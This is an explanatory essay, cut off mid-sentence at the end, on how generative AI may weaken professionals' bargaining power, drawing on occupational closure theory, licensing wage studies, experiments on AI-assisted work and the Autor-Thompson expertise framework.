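# Generative AI and professional bargaining power: what happens when expertise becomes easier to obtain

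## What lets a profession control entry and raise its pay?

Professional bargaining power is the ability of lawyers, doctors, translators and other trained workers to get better terms from the people who pay them. Much of this power has come from scarcity. Few people know how to draft a merger agreement or interpret a scan, and in some fields the law forbids most others to sell the service even if they learn how. Generative AI, meaning computer systems that produce text, images or software code on request, now gives clients, junior staff and outsiders much of the knowledge that used to be scarce. How much this weakens professionals depends on what kept their pay high before. Sociologists and economists were studying that question long before generative AI existed.

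The central concept is occupational closure, the ways an occupation limits who may do its work. In American medicine, for example, physicians need a license to practice, which requires a medical degree, and medical schools have a limited number of places. Conversable Economist's blog post *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026) reports figures from the economists Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson, who compared those places with the number of likely patients. Between 1980 and 2025, the US population grew by 50 percent and the population over 64 by 140 percent, while first-year places at schools that award the MD degree grew by 34 percent. There were 2.3 applicants for every place in 2025, so the slower growth was not due to a lack of interest from students. The United States now has 2.7 practicing physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group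 of mostly rich countries.

The blog's author likes knowing that a doctor has completed the courses and training, but thinks the figures fit the view that regulation also keeps physicians' pay high. They do, but they don't prove it, because MD schools are not the only way into American practice, and new schools are expensive to build whether or not anyone wants to keep competitors out.

### From guilds to contested work

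In the classic definition by the German sociologist Max Weber, a social relationship is closed when its rules exclude certain people, limit their participation or attach conditions to it (*Open and Closed Relationships*, 1947). The conditions he listed, which trainee lawyers would recognize, include qualifying tests, periods of probation and election by existing members. People close a group when they expect to gain more from monopoly than from new members, and they may reopen it when that changes. Medieval guilds recruited when numbers made them safer and restricted entry when they wanted to protect the value of membership. Weber also thought that people who wanted to maintain quality usually also wanted to protect a limited stock of opportunities. If he was right, it is often pointless to ask whether a license exists to protect patients or doctors' incomes, because the same rule does both.

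Tholen (2016), in *Symbolic closure*, recounts Weber's view that educational certificates were taking over the role that proof of noble ancestry had once played. Tholen also describes the distinction the British sociologist Frank Parkin drew in the 1970s between exclusion, in which a group shuts out those below it, and usurpation, in which a group tries to take a larger share from those above. A medical association that opposes letting nurses prescribe drugs is practicing exclusion, and nurses who campaign for the right to prescribe are practicing usurpation, though they may well be excluding care assistants at the same time. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, reviewing Parkin's book for the London Review of Books, was unimpressed by much of it but found sound its observation that a legally protected qualification gets people into good positions even when they control no productive property.

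The American sociologist Andrew Abbott shifted attention from the members of a profession to the work they do. In *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), he argued that professions compete with one another for control of tasks and that this competition determined their history. He collected lawyers' complaints about unqualified practice in England from 1870 to 1940 and in two American states from 1910 to 1950. American lawyers mostly fought corporations for work, while British lawyers mostly fought the state. The American bar also signed national agreements with competitors, including collection agencies in 1937, trust companies in 1941 and accountants in 1944. Abbott paid these agreements little attention because he thought they had little to do with what happened in workplaces, where a profession can lose work that an agreement reserves for it.

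Abbott's 1988 book, *The System of Professions*, used this to define a profession. Many occupations compete for areas of work, but a profession can use abstract knowledge to claim new kinds of problem as its own. A later review, also titled *The system of professions*, highlights the book's account of librarians. Cataloguing was an esoteric skill until librarians codified it, and it then became work for the occupation's clerical staff. In Abbott's theory, a profession that loses one area of work can claim another, but the reviewer concedes that the theory cannot predict who will win these contests.

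### Five sources of closure

In 2002 the sociologist Kim Weeden asked whether closure affects earnings and distinguished four ways it might. An occupation can restrict the supply of workers, raise overall demand for its kind of service, draw existing demand away from neighboring occupations, or signal quality to buyers who cannot judge it themselves. Researchers in this tradition commonly study five sources of closure, which do not all work in the same way.

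Licenses restrict supply and also channel demand, because a client who wants a reserved task done has to hire a license holder. They also signal that the holder has met some minimum standard. Licenses depend on politics, since legislators can amend what they grant. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, which follows American licensing requirements from 1870 to 2020, models them as the outcome of political incentives and market conditions. Courts and regulators are now arguing over how far these laws apply to AI systems.

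Credentials, such as degrees that employers require but the law does not, also restrict supply and signal quality. They are less binding than licenses because an employer can drop the requirement. They also lose force as more people hold them, and Tholen reports that 41 percent of people aged 25 to 34 in OECD countries had a tertiary qualification by 2014. Tholen also cites the American sociologist Randall Collins, who holds that schooling adds little to the skills managers and professionals use, which they learn mainly on the job. If Collins is even partly right, easier access to textbook knowledge would leave much of the credential barrier in place, because that part of the barrier does not depend on knowledge.

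Standardized training means that everyone with a qualification has followed the same curriculum, which mainly makes the qualification a stronger signal of what they can do. A hospital that hires a radiographer from another region knows what the radiographer was taught, so radiographers can move and employers have to compete for them. But standardization also makes each worker easier to replace with another graduate of the same program.

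Professional associations lobby for the other sources of closure and for rules that create demand. German law, for instance, creates demand for chimney sweeps by requiring property owners to hire them at set intervals. Associations also run further training and networks that help members look better than outsiders, and sometimes be better.

Unions can raise pay without restricting entry, because they bargain collectively and can threaten to strike. If the same agreement covers every train driver, an employer gains nothing by looking for a cheaper one. Parkin calls this usurpation. Union bargaining matters less to American professionals than the other sources of bargaining power, since only about 10 percent of US workers, and about 7 percent in the private sector, belong to a union, according to Conversable Economist.

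Weeden's results partly supported the theory. According to the summary in Witteveen's *Class origin closure* (2026), college credentials, licensing and certification, and unionization explained most of the pay gaps between American occupations, even after Weeden accounted for workers' education and experience. But 66 percent of the variation in earnings was within occupations, so differences between occupations cannot explain it. Witteveen's own study of three decades of British surveys adds an informal kind of closure. Occupations with a larger share of people from privileged families paid more, even after he accounted for credentials, licenses and unions, and the gains went disproportionately to people from those families. He cites research on elite recruiters who ask themselves whether they would enjoy being stuck at an airport with the candidate. Learning corporate finance from a chatbot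 would not help an applicant meet that criterion.

### Skill, law and bargaining power

Scarce skill, legal barriers and bargaining power are different things, though they are easy to conflate when discussing closure. An occupation's expertise requirement is the knowledge and training a person needs to do its tasks at a professional level. A license is permission to do the work, but skilled people may lack one and license holders may have rather little skill. Expertise requirements and licenses can both produce a scarcity premium, the part of a wage that exists because few people are able or allowed to do the work. Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms in a deal. It depends largely on each side's outside option, which is what a worker or an employer can get elsewhere if they do not agree.

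Even highly trained public employees can have weak outside options. Parkin (1979) observed in *Marxism and Class Theory* that teachers, nurses and social workers have fewer chances than private-sector staff to take their skills to a competing employer, so they have to negotiate every improvement with a monopoly employer on a tight budget. Economists would say that such an employer has monopsony power, meaning it can pay less than a worker's output is worth without losing many workers. In the textbook model, the shortfall depends on how readily people leave. If a 1 percent pay cut would eventually reduce its staff by 4 percent, the employer's most profitable wage is four-fifths of what the last worker hired adds to revenue. If hardly anyone would leave, the most profitable wage is much lower.

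Consider a lawyer who drafts and litigates commercial contracts for a firm in a mid-sized American city. The figures here are invented. The firm would pay up to $200,000 a year to keep her, and her best alternative job pays $130,000. Any salary between the two leaves both sides better off than parting. A simple model of the bargain is

pay = outside option + share × (employer's maximum − outside option)

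where the share, between 0 and 1, measures how hard she can bargain. At a share of one half she earns $165,000.

Suppose first that her skill becomes less scarce. With an AI system, paralegals in the firm can write a competent brief. The court still accepts only a licensed lawyer as the client's advocate, and rival firms still need licensed lawyers, so both figures may stay where they are and her salary with them. (If one lawyer can now sign off the work that used to take five, the firm needs fewer license holders, and her license protects her less than it seems to.)

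If a state relaxes its restrictions on legal practice and allows trained non-lawyers to handle routine contracts, a lawyer with a rare record in complicated trials loses some routine work but keeps her rate. Her skill is as scarce as before, and clients with complicated disputes still have nobody else to go to.

Finally, her pay can fall even if her skill, her license and the law stay the same. If the firm finds a contractor who will cover her work for $150,000, the most it will pay her falls to that figure, and the same even split gives her $140,000. If instead the only other large firm in the city closes, her best alternative drops to $90,000, and with the firm's maximum back at $200,000, she earns $145,000.

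Something like this happened to English lawyers. In 1892 the president of the Law Society, quoted by Abbott, said that the commercial legal business of the City of London had practically left the High Court. Merchants were tired of the delay and expense and preferred to take their disputes to an arbitrator, even one who knew "about as much of law as he does of theology". The court's formal authority did not bring them back, because they had found an alternative that was good enough.

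### What a license adds to pay

Brookings' *How occupational licensing matters for wages and careers* reports median hourly wages in the United States of $25.00 for licensed workers and $18.80 for unlicensed workers, a gap of about a third. Much of that gap comes from differences in age, education and other factors that would raise licensed workers' pay anyway. The license premium is the gap that remains between otherwise similar workers.

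In the broadest recent study, *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, Hartley and Kleiner (2026) used surveys from 44 countries and found that licensed workers earn 6 to 19 percent more than comparable unlicensed workers, depending on how the statistical comparison is set up. They rely on workers' own reports of whether they hold a required license, and their surveys concentrate on the formal sector. In a summary of the work, they put the licensed share of the American workforce at about 5 percent in the 1950s and roughly 25 percent by the early 2000s.

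Licensed and unlicensed workers are difficult to compare because people who obtain licenses may be more able in ways that surveys miss. Blair and Chung (2024), in *Licensure as a Credential*, found that licensed workers had scored higher on measures of mathematics, English and science ability before they entered the labor market. A study that ignores this difference will overstate how much a license raises pay.

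The licensing premium also differs between occupations. *Analyzing the Effects of Occupational Licensing on Earnings Inequality* (Bae, Kleiner and colleagues, 2025) found that the average premium in the United States rose slightly from 1983 to 2019. It rose significantly in high-paying occupations but not in lower-paying ones. The study compares workers in 22 licensed occupations with all other workers, according to a brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Bae and colleagues think the pattern is consistent with growing demand for skill, since the highly skilled occupations have more rigorous requirements. A technology that supplies skill would threaten a premium based on demand for that skill more than a premium based on the legal barrier.

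The sociologist Beth Redbird, in *Occupational licensing has no effect on wages*, a summary of her 2017 journal article, found the opposite on pay. She used data on more than 4.5 million workers in 500 occupations over 30 years, and searched the statutes of all fifty states to learn when each licensing law began. She could then compare, for example, licensed hairdressers in one state with unlicensed hairdressers in another in the same year, and follow wages after a law passed. The typical weekly wage fell by only 0.19 to 1.23 percent, with no lasting change after twenty years. The number of workers in the occupation rose by more than 7 percent on average, and the shares of women and black workers also rose. Redbird argues that unlicensed occupations have their own barriers, such as personal contacts and employers' tastes, and that a license replaces these with a published list of steps, which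 new vocational schools then teach.

Redbird's result seriously challenges the idea that a license always creates scarcity, but it is weaker evidence about the old professions. Licensing grew fastest in blue-collar work during the period she studied, and every state licensed doctors and lawyers long before that period began, so there are no unlicensed American surgeons or trial lawyers to compare with licensed ones. A new license for massage therapists may open a path into the trade, but we may learn little from that about a medical license backed by a limited number of training places. Her result is compatible with the rising premium at the top of the pay scale.

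Part of the licensing wage premium may also come from the license's value as a signal of quality. In separate research, Blair and Chung found that certification, a credential that people may work without, raised white men's wages as much as a license did. For women and black men, a license raised wages more than certification did, and licensed women and minority workers faced smaller pay gaps than their unlicensed peers. For white men at least, excluding unlicensed workers seems to have raised pay little beyond what proof of quality did.

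### Measuring the effect of a shock

Licenses may protect jobs as well as wages. Blair and Chung tested this in two recessions with difference-in-differences, a method that compares how an affected group and a less affected group change after an event. Studies of AI and employment use it constantly, and the COVID-19 recession makes a convenient worked example. These are the average unemployment rates for American workers before and after it began:

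| | Before | After | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed workers | 4.3% | 6.5% | +2.2 |
| Licensed workers | 1.5% | 2.7% | +1.2 |

Licensed workers already had lower unemployment before the recession, so the method compares how much unemployment rose in each group. It rose by 0.96 percentage points less among licensed workers. With controls for ability, education, industry and other characteristics, the estimated difference is 0.82 points for the COVID-19 recession and 1.11 for the Great Recession of 2008. The difference came from layoffs rather than quits, and licensed workers did not take a smaller wage premium in exchange for the extra security.

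These results assume that the gap between licensed and unlicensed workers would have moved as it had before if there had been no recession, which no one can observe directly. Blair and Chung tested this assumption by repeating the analysis with a made-up recession in the middle of the calm years beforehand, and found no effect, as they should have. Unemployment rose by fewer percentage points among licensed workers than among unlicensed workers, but relative to where each group started, it rose by 80 percent among licensed workers and about 50 percent among unlicensed workers. Licensing may therefore look less protective to a reader interested in relative risk.

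To apply the method to generative AI, researchers need to decide which workers count as affected. Most use an AI exposure score, the share of an occupation's tasks that language models (the systems behind chatbots) can do or speed up. A model or human raters judge each task on a list. If 12 of a paralegal's 20 tasks qualify, the score is 0.6. Some versions give partial credit to tasks that need additional software.

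The score measures the technology's potential, not whether anyone at the paralegal's firm uses it. It also doesn't distinguish between a tool that helps the paralegal and one that replaces her. It goes out of date quickly, because models in 2026 may routinely do tasks that raters judged beyond the models of 2023. Two occupations with the same score can have very different prospects if the law requires a licensed person's signature in one and clients of the other can stop hiring its members.

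## Can people without training do expert work with AI?

High AI exposure weakens the bargaining power of an occupation's members only if somebody else can use a language model to produce work that clients or employers will accept instead of theirs. For example, a trainee, an accountant or a client with no legal training might draft a contract that a law firm partner used to draft. *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms* (Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can operate generative AI in ordinary language, which lets other occupations and laypeople attempt professional tasks such as legal advice. How well people do these tasks with AI differs a good deal between juniors, workers from adjacent fields and laypeople.

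### The early experiments

The best-known early experiments compared stronger and weaker workers in the same occupation. In 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 444 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases, and let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT. That group finished about 0.8 standard deviations faster, and graders who did not know who had used it rated the group's work about 0.4 standard deviations higher. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain in quality would lift an average writer above roughly two-thirds of those working without the tool. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas, 2026), a running review of such studies, reports that the weaker writers gained the most.

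Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software firm that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by about 15 percent on average. Less experienced agents improved by 30 to 35 percent, while the most skilled gained little and in some cases did slightly worse work. The assistant was trained on the conversations of successful agents, and *Verified, not generated* (2026) attributes the newcomers' large gains to this training, which passed on the best agents' habits without those agents having to teach them.

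Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran their experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom received GPT-4. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarizes the version that appeared in a journal in March 2026. On a product-development exercise, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more subtasks, worked about 25 percent faster and produced work that graders rated about 32 percent higher. Those who had scored in the bottom half on an initial test improved by 31 percent, and those in the top half by 11 percent. (The 2023 working paper gave 43 and 17 percent, and many articles still repeat those figures.)

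Such gains narrow the gap between strong and weak consultants. Suppose, using made-up scores, that a strong consultant's work earns 100 points and a weak one's earns 70. The gains above would raise those scores to 111 and about 92, so the weak consultant would trail by 17 percent instead of 30. An employer would then have less reason to pay extra for the strong one.

The researchers also set a brand strategy case in which consultants had to reconcile a spreadsheet with clues in interview notes. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews. Without AI, 84.5 percent of consultants got the right answer, compared with 70.6 percent of those using GPT-4 and 60 percent of those who used it after a brief introduction to writing prompts. Later models may well solve that case. Employers should worry more that experienced consultants trusted a plausible wrong answer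 on work close to their daily jobs.

### Do weaker workers still gain more?

With the AI models of 2025, less educated people could outperform better-educated people working without AI, at least when someone else defined the task. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,174 Argentine adults, run between September and November 2025. Participants read an email from a boss, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a workplace problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1. Without the assistant, people who had completed more than half of a postsecondary degree outscored less educated people by 0.55 standard deviations. With it, the gap was 0.14. The less educated group scored 1.24 with AI, compared with 0.55 for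 the better-educated group without it.

The less educated participants' improvement depended mostly on having the assistant. In a follow-up without it, those who had used it earlier did slightly better than those who had not, but they still trailed their better-educated counterparts by 0.20 standard deviations. The task also required no knowledge of any particular firm or profession, so the experiment is better evidence about general office work than about law or engineering.

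Several recent studies, however, found that people with more expertise get better results with AI. Cruces and colleagues cite research by Daniotti and others on more than 160,000 software developers, which found that the gains went mainly to experienced developers, with little sign of benefit for those early in their careers. Earlier trials with nearly 5,000 developers had found larger gains among the less experienced. In *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025), professional artists and laypeople used the same image generator, and the artists produced more accurate copies and more varied ideas.

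*Who Uses AI (and How)?* (Imas, 2026) convincingly explains much of the disagreement. Controlled experiments usually give everyone the tool and a well-defined task, whereas at work people choose whether to use AI and what to ask it. One trial gave Kenyan small-business owners an adviser based on GPT-4 and let them decide what to ask. Revenues rose by more than 15 percent at businesses that had been doing well and fell by roughly 8 percent at those that had been doing badly. Both groups got similar advice, but the struggling owners asked about harder, more open-ended problems, for which the adviser was less useful.

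However, people other than the established experts may gain the most. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had participants teach themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. Skill at eliciting, filtering and verifying the model's answers predicted who benefited, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked this skill gained little or even did worse with the model. A junior who is good at it may overtake a senior who isn't, which would unsettle a profession's pay scale in a different way from simply narrowing pay gaps.

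### Workers from adjacent fields

All of this concerns people doing work they were hired for or tasks that anyone might attempt. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested whether AI lets people do the core work of another occupation. Their experiment took place at IG, a British financial technology firm, with 12 web analysts who write investing articles for the company's website, 26 marketing specialists, and 40 technology specialists such as software developers. Each participant planned an article and then wrote it, some with the firm's AI tools and some without. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives the average grades, on a scale from 1 to 5:

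| | Plan without AI | Plan with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | about 3.4 |

With AI, the marketing and technology specialists planned as well as the analysts. In writing, the marketing specialists almost matched the analysts, but the technology specialists scored about 3.4 with or without AI. Everyone saved time with AI. The writing phase took an average of 22 minutes with it and 87 without, according to *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026).

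The technology specialists worked from the same drafts as the marketers but could not judge them. Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’*, describe how the specialists cut marketing language they saw no use for, made articles too short for search engines, and deleted the lines that invite a reader to act. One data scientist admitted to having "added random stuff" to make an article sound more like marketing.

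The difference of 0.04 between analysts and marketers means very little, because the experiment included only 12 analysts, split between those with AI and those without. It was also designed in 2024, when models were weaker. Still, a larger study fits the result. Among 776 employees at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, AI narrowed the gap between technical and commercial specialists, whose proposals became more balanced. AI seems able to supply much of the expertise that someone in a neighboring occupation lacks, provided they already know what good work looks like.

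### Checking an answer in an unfamiliar field

The main objection to the idea that AI makes expertise easy to obtain is that a person has to know a field to check an answer in it. The technology specialists' trouble is an example. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, build this objection into a mathematical model of a firm. Each problem has a difficulty between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. A junior with knowledge *x* solves everything up to difficulty *x* and takes the rest to a senior expert. Juniors who know more cost more but take up less of the expert's time, so the firm hires at the knowledge level where the two costs balance.

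The firm then brings in AI to do every problem up to difficulty *r*. The AI gets a share *h* of them wrong, and its mistakes look like correct answers to anyone who couldn't have solved the problem. Juniors therefore have to check everything and redo what is wrong. If checking a problem takes *c* times as long as doing it by hand, and redoing it takes *d* times as long, the number of juniors the firm needs for each one it had before is

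juniors needed = (1 − *r*) + (*c* + *h* × *d*) × *r*

The best level of knowledge for each junior is the old level divided by this number, unless that falls below *r*, in which case it is *r*. (It cannot exceed 1, which is complete knowledge.)

One of the paper's illustrations sets *c* at 0.4 and *d* at 0.8. With the illustration's wages and consulting costs, a firm without AI hires juniors who can solve the easiest 41 percent of problems. If AI takes over the easiest 70 percent and gets one in ten of those wrong, the firm needs only 0.64 juniors for each one it had, but each must be able to solve 70 percent of the problems. The expertise requirement for an entry-level job therefore rises even though AI does most of the work. If the firm instead uses AI to extend what juniors can do, in the model it can hire people who know less.

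The model's assumption that a checker must know as much as the AI covers fits some work better than others. A restaurant owner can see whether a new website takes bookings without reading its code, though probably not whether it exposes customers' card details. A missing clause in a contract may do no harm until a dispute arises years later, when it is too late to check. The need for expert checking protects professionals most where errors stay hidden for a long time.

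Experts have an advantage in checking AI's work, but it may be smaller than they think. They can miss errors too, as the consultants did. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 licensed physicians who assess skin conditions each answered 16 questions with a language model's help. The researchers did not tell them that some of its answers were wrong. The physicians' accuracy improved, but they also relied on the model when they should not have.

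### Laypeople with medical questions

Clients have started to consult AI before they consult a professional. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll by the health research organization KFF in which 32 percent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41 percent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

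Bean and colleagues tested the use of language models for medical questions in a randomized trial with 1,298 members of the public. When given the medical scenarios directly, the models identified the correct condition in 94.9 percent of them. Members of the public using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, who report these figures in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), think much of the danger lies at the start of a consultation, before anyone has turned a vague complaint into a medical problem. Doctors do that by taking a history. In a 1975 study of 80 new patients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and history alone matched their final diagnosis in 66 cases.

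A layperson often doesn't know which facts matter, so a model has to ask. In July 2026 Hua and colleagues tested whether versions of the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would do so with four scripted patients. One patient's first message reported vomiting and suspected food poisoning. All three models replied with home care advice and a list of warning signs, and none asked about chronic illness or regular medication. The patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose, which can be an emergency. Across the four patients and three models, 9 of 12 first replies gave home care advice before the patient had answered any questions. A short instruction to ask first reduced that to none, but still only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication.

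Exchanges can also go wrong later on. In *SIM-UT* (2026), a test with simulated patients, medical chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and the medical model MedGemma recognized emergencies such as reduced fetal movements, but dropped the warning when the patient played the symptoms down without adding any new medical fact. A doctor would expect frightened or busy patients to play down their symptoms. These results may not hold for real patients, and *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of the failures in such tests to how researchers set them up.

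Laypeople do much better with AI when they don't have to formulate the question themselves. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to people with little or no experience in the field. Access to 2025 models multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 4.16. With AI, they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, but the sample was small, and the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found that novices doing physical laboratory work were no more likely to complete the main series of tasks with AI than without it, although they got further on some individual steps.

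### Agents that finish whole tasks

On many of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the models alone scored higher than the novices who used them. The models in Bean's trial also did far better alone than when members of the public used them. These results suggest that an untrained person may sometimes get better work by handing the whole job to AI. AI agents make this possible because they carry out a series of steps themselves and return a finished product.

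The best evidence so far comes from programming. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), novices and experts worked with coding agents, and the novices submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. People who had used agents also did not do much better than others when they had to extend the program. These limits will matter to an employer who has to maintain a program for ten years, but may not matter to a client who needs it once.

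AI agents don't help everyone, even within a profession. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), robotics developers at a company finished no more tasks with an agent than without one and worked no faster, partly because they had little experience with agents. In *From Junior to Senior* (2026), junior developers avoided agents when the changes might grow beyond what they could review, while senior developers gave agents small pieces of work and insisted on being able to check each one.

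The evidence that AI narrows the gap with experts is therefore strong for juniors on well-defined tasks, reasonably good for workers in adjacent roles who can recognize good work, and weak for laypeople who have to describe the problem and judge the answer themselves. Agents help laypeople most when the result is easy to test, as with the restaurant's booking page. A trainee with an agent can produce something closer to a partner's draft, but the partner can give the same work to the agent and may no longer need the trainee.

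## What happens to wages when a profession becomes easier to enter?

If an accountant can produce a usable contract with an AI agent, contract lawyers have more competitors, and their pay may fall. But a lawyer with the same agent can finish more contracts in a week, which makes each hour of their work worth more. The net effect on pay depends largely on which parts of the job the AI takes over and on how much more legal work clients buy when its price falls.

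Computers have already moved the pay of two similar occupations in opposite directions. In 1980, American accounting clerks and inventory clerks both spent much of their time on routine record-keeping that software later took over. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compared the two occupations in 1980 and 2018, with hourly pay adjusted for inflation:

| | Pay, 1980 | Pay, 2018 | Change | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Change |
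|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% | 538,000 | 1.48 million | +175% |

Both jobs were full of tasks that computers could do, so a score for exposure to computers would not have predicted the difference.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Autor and Thompson explain the difference by the work that remained. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic but left them with problems such as accounts that do not reconcile, so fewer people could do the job. Inventory clerks' work became open to more people because software took over the hardest parts, tracking and price calculations, and left them to count, stock and weigh goods.

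Autor and Thompson's model makes two main assumptions. The first is that a person who can do a hard task can also do every easier one. The second is that tasks come in bundles, and everyone in an occupation has to be able to do all the tasks in the bundle that machines do not. For instance, most professionals who travel for work keep their own receipts, because nobody else knows what each expense was for. In the strict version of the model, who can enter depends only on the hardest remaining task, so removing an easy task would change nothing. For their measurements, Autor and Thompson instead use the average difficulty of the remaining tasks, which rises when easy tasks disappear. This seems closer to real jobs. A clerk who was poor at difficult reconciliations could once make up for it by filing quickly, but not if the filing is gone.

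The model predicts that when a job becomes easier to enter, more people will do it and each will earn less. A fall in demand for an occupation's work, by contrast, usually reduces both employment and pay.

The inventory clerks fit this prediction well. Online shopping created a lot of warehouse work, and higher demand alone should have raised the clerks' pay, but their pay fell. The accounting clerks are a less certain case. Autor and Thompson concede that once each clerk could do more bookkeeping, there may not have been enough of it to occupy them all. Average pay can also rise because the least skilled clerks leave, even if nobody who stays gets a raise.

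Whether a task counts as expert work depends on the occupation. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay that applies the framework to AI, Autor and Thompson say proofreading is expert work for an editorial assistant but not for a professor. They expect AI coding tools to raise the pay of senior software engineers by taking over their routine debugging, and to lower the pay of juniors, whose most valuable skill was writing code that works. If AI can diagnose complex conditions, doctors' pay may fall. Pay could rise for nurse practitioners, who have advanced training but often aren't allowed to make such diagnoses. That would require a change in what the law lets them do.

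### Measuring expertise by vocabulary

To test the theory on more than two kinds of clerk, Autor and Thompson needed to measure the expertise in thousands of tasks without judging each one themselves, so they used the words in official job descriptions. Specialists coin words for things that outsiders rarely discuss, so a description full of rare words from a single field probably describes expert work. "Elasticity" counts as an expert word because it is uncommon and usually comes from economics. "Pernicious" is also uncommon, but it doesn't count because it appears in medicine, law, journalism and literature. The researchers took word frequencies from a guide to American educational reading and corrected them with a list of words that fourth graders know.

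On average, occupations that score one standard deviation higher on the measure pay between 16 and 31 percent more, but some scores are odd. Dental assistants, for example, score higher than computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much. The measure also underrates tasks that experts describe in ordinary words, such as devising procedures for testing materials.

Autor and Thompson compared the task descriptions of 303 American occupations in 1977 with those in 2018. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 percent and its employment fell relative to other occupations. Apart from changes in expertise, occupations that gained tasks grew and paid more. Those that lost tasks shrank, but their pay did not fall.

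Those comparisons can't establish causation, since an occupation might add difficult tasks because it is already prospering. The researchers therefore used only the 1977 descriptions to calculate how much the average expertise required in each occupation would change if all its routine tasks disappeared. Wages later rose where the predicted requirement was higher and fell where it was lower. This is the best evidence for the framework, and it helps explain why routine occupations lost jobs over those decades without consistently losing pay. However, it mostly concerns software that follows explicit rules. Language models can also do tasks whose rules nobody could write down, and many of those tasks are difficult.

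### How AI changes the entry threshold

*Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) applies the same idea to generative AI. Its main addition is that AI can make a task easier without taking it over, as when a paralegal drafts a brief with guidance from an AI assistant. The paper estimates how many more people could qualify for each of 923 American occupations.

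They began by asking GPT-5.2 to rate 19,265 tasks from O*NET, the US government's occupational database, on a five-point scale of expertise and to estimate how many months of training each task requires. The typical estimates for the five levels were 0.25, 1, 4, 12 and 60 months. An occupation's entry threshold is the average training time across its tasks, with core tasks counting twice as much as supplementary ones.

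They then removed every task that current AI could do at least 80 percent of, which was 21 percent of the total. Finally, the model rated each task again, assuming the worker had a capable AI assistant. The share of tasks at the 12-month level fell from 30 percent to 8 percent. Across the economy, making the remaining tasks easier lowers thresholds much more than removing tasks does.

This example applies the calculation to a contract lawyer with four equally important tasks. The tasks and ratings are invented, but the training times are the ones given above.

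| Task | Months of training without AI | Months of training with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Filing documents | 1 | none (AI does it) |
| Drafting standard clauses | 4 | 1 |
| Researching case law | 12 | 4 |
| Negotiating disputed terms | 60 | 12 |
| Average of the tasks people do | 19.3 | 5.7 |

If AI only took over the filing, the average would rise to 25.3 months, much as software raised the requirements for accounting clerks. If AI also made drafting and research easier but didn't help with negotiations, the average would be 21.7 months, still higher than at the start. So the job would become easier to enter only if AI helped with negotiations, the hardest part.

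The last step is to count the workers whose expertise falls between the old threshold and the new one. Hosseini and Lichtinger assume that each worker has the level of expertise their current occupation requires. They call the share of the workforce that newly qualifies for an occupation its Potential Supply Shift. The average is about 0.11, meaning that AI qualifies about another 11 percent of American workers for the typical occupation.

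The share of the workforce that newly qualifies for an occupation often differs between occupations with the same AI exposure. AI can do about 30 percent of the tasks of both university teaching assistants and aerospace engineers. The teaching assistants lose relatively expert tasks, such as grading and preparing course materials, so almost 30 percent of the workforce newly qualifies for their job. Hardly anyone newly qualifies as an aerospace engineer, because the engineers lose documentation and record-keeping, which raises the average difficulty of their remaining tasks, and because few workers are just below the required level of expertise. Across all occupations, the share of tasks that AI can automate explains only 7 percent of the variation in the supply shift.

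### Productivity against scarcity

Most people who newly qualify for an occupation will not enter it, because they have other jobs they could do or prefer. But the occupation can grow considerably even if only a small share of them enter. Suppose it employs 1 percent of the workforce and another 11 percent newly qualifies. If just under 3 percent of the newly qualified moved in, the occupation would grow by 30 percent.

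The Potential Productivity Gain, the share of working time that AI could save, has the opposite effect. Hosseini and Lichtinger put the average at 17 percent, which they consider a conservative estimate. A worker who needs 17 percent less time for the same work can produce about 20 percent more per hour.

For small changes, the two forces combine as follows:

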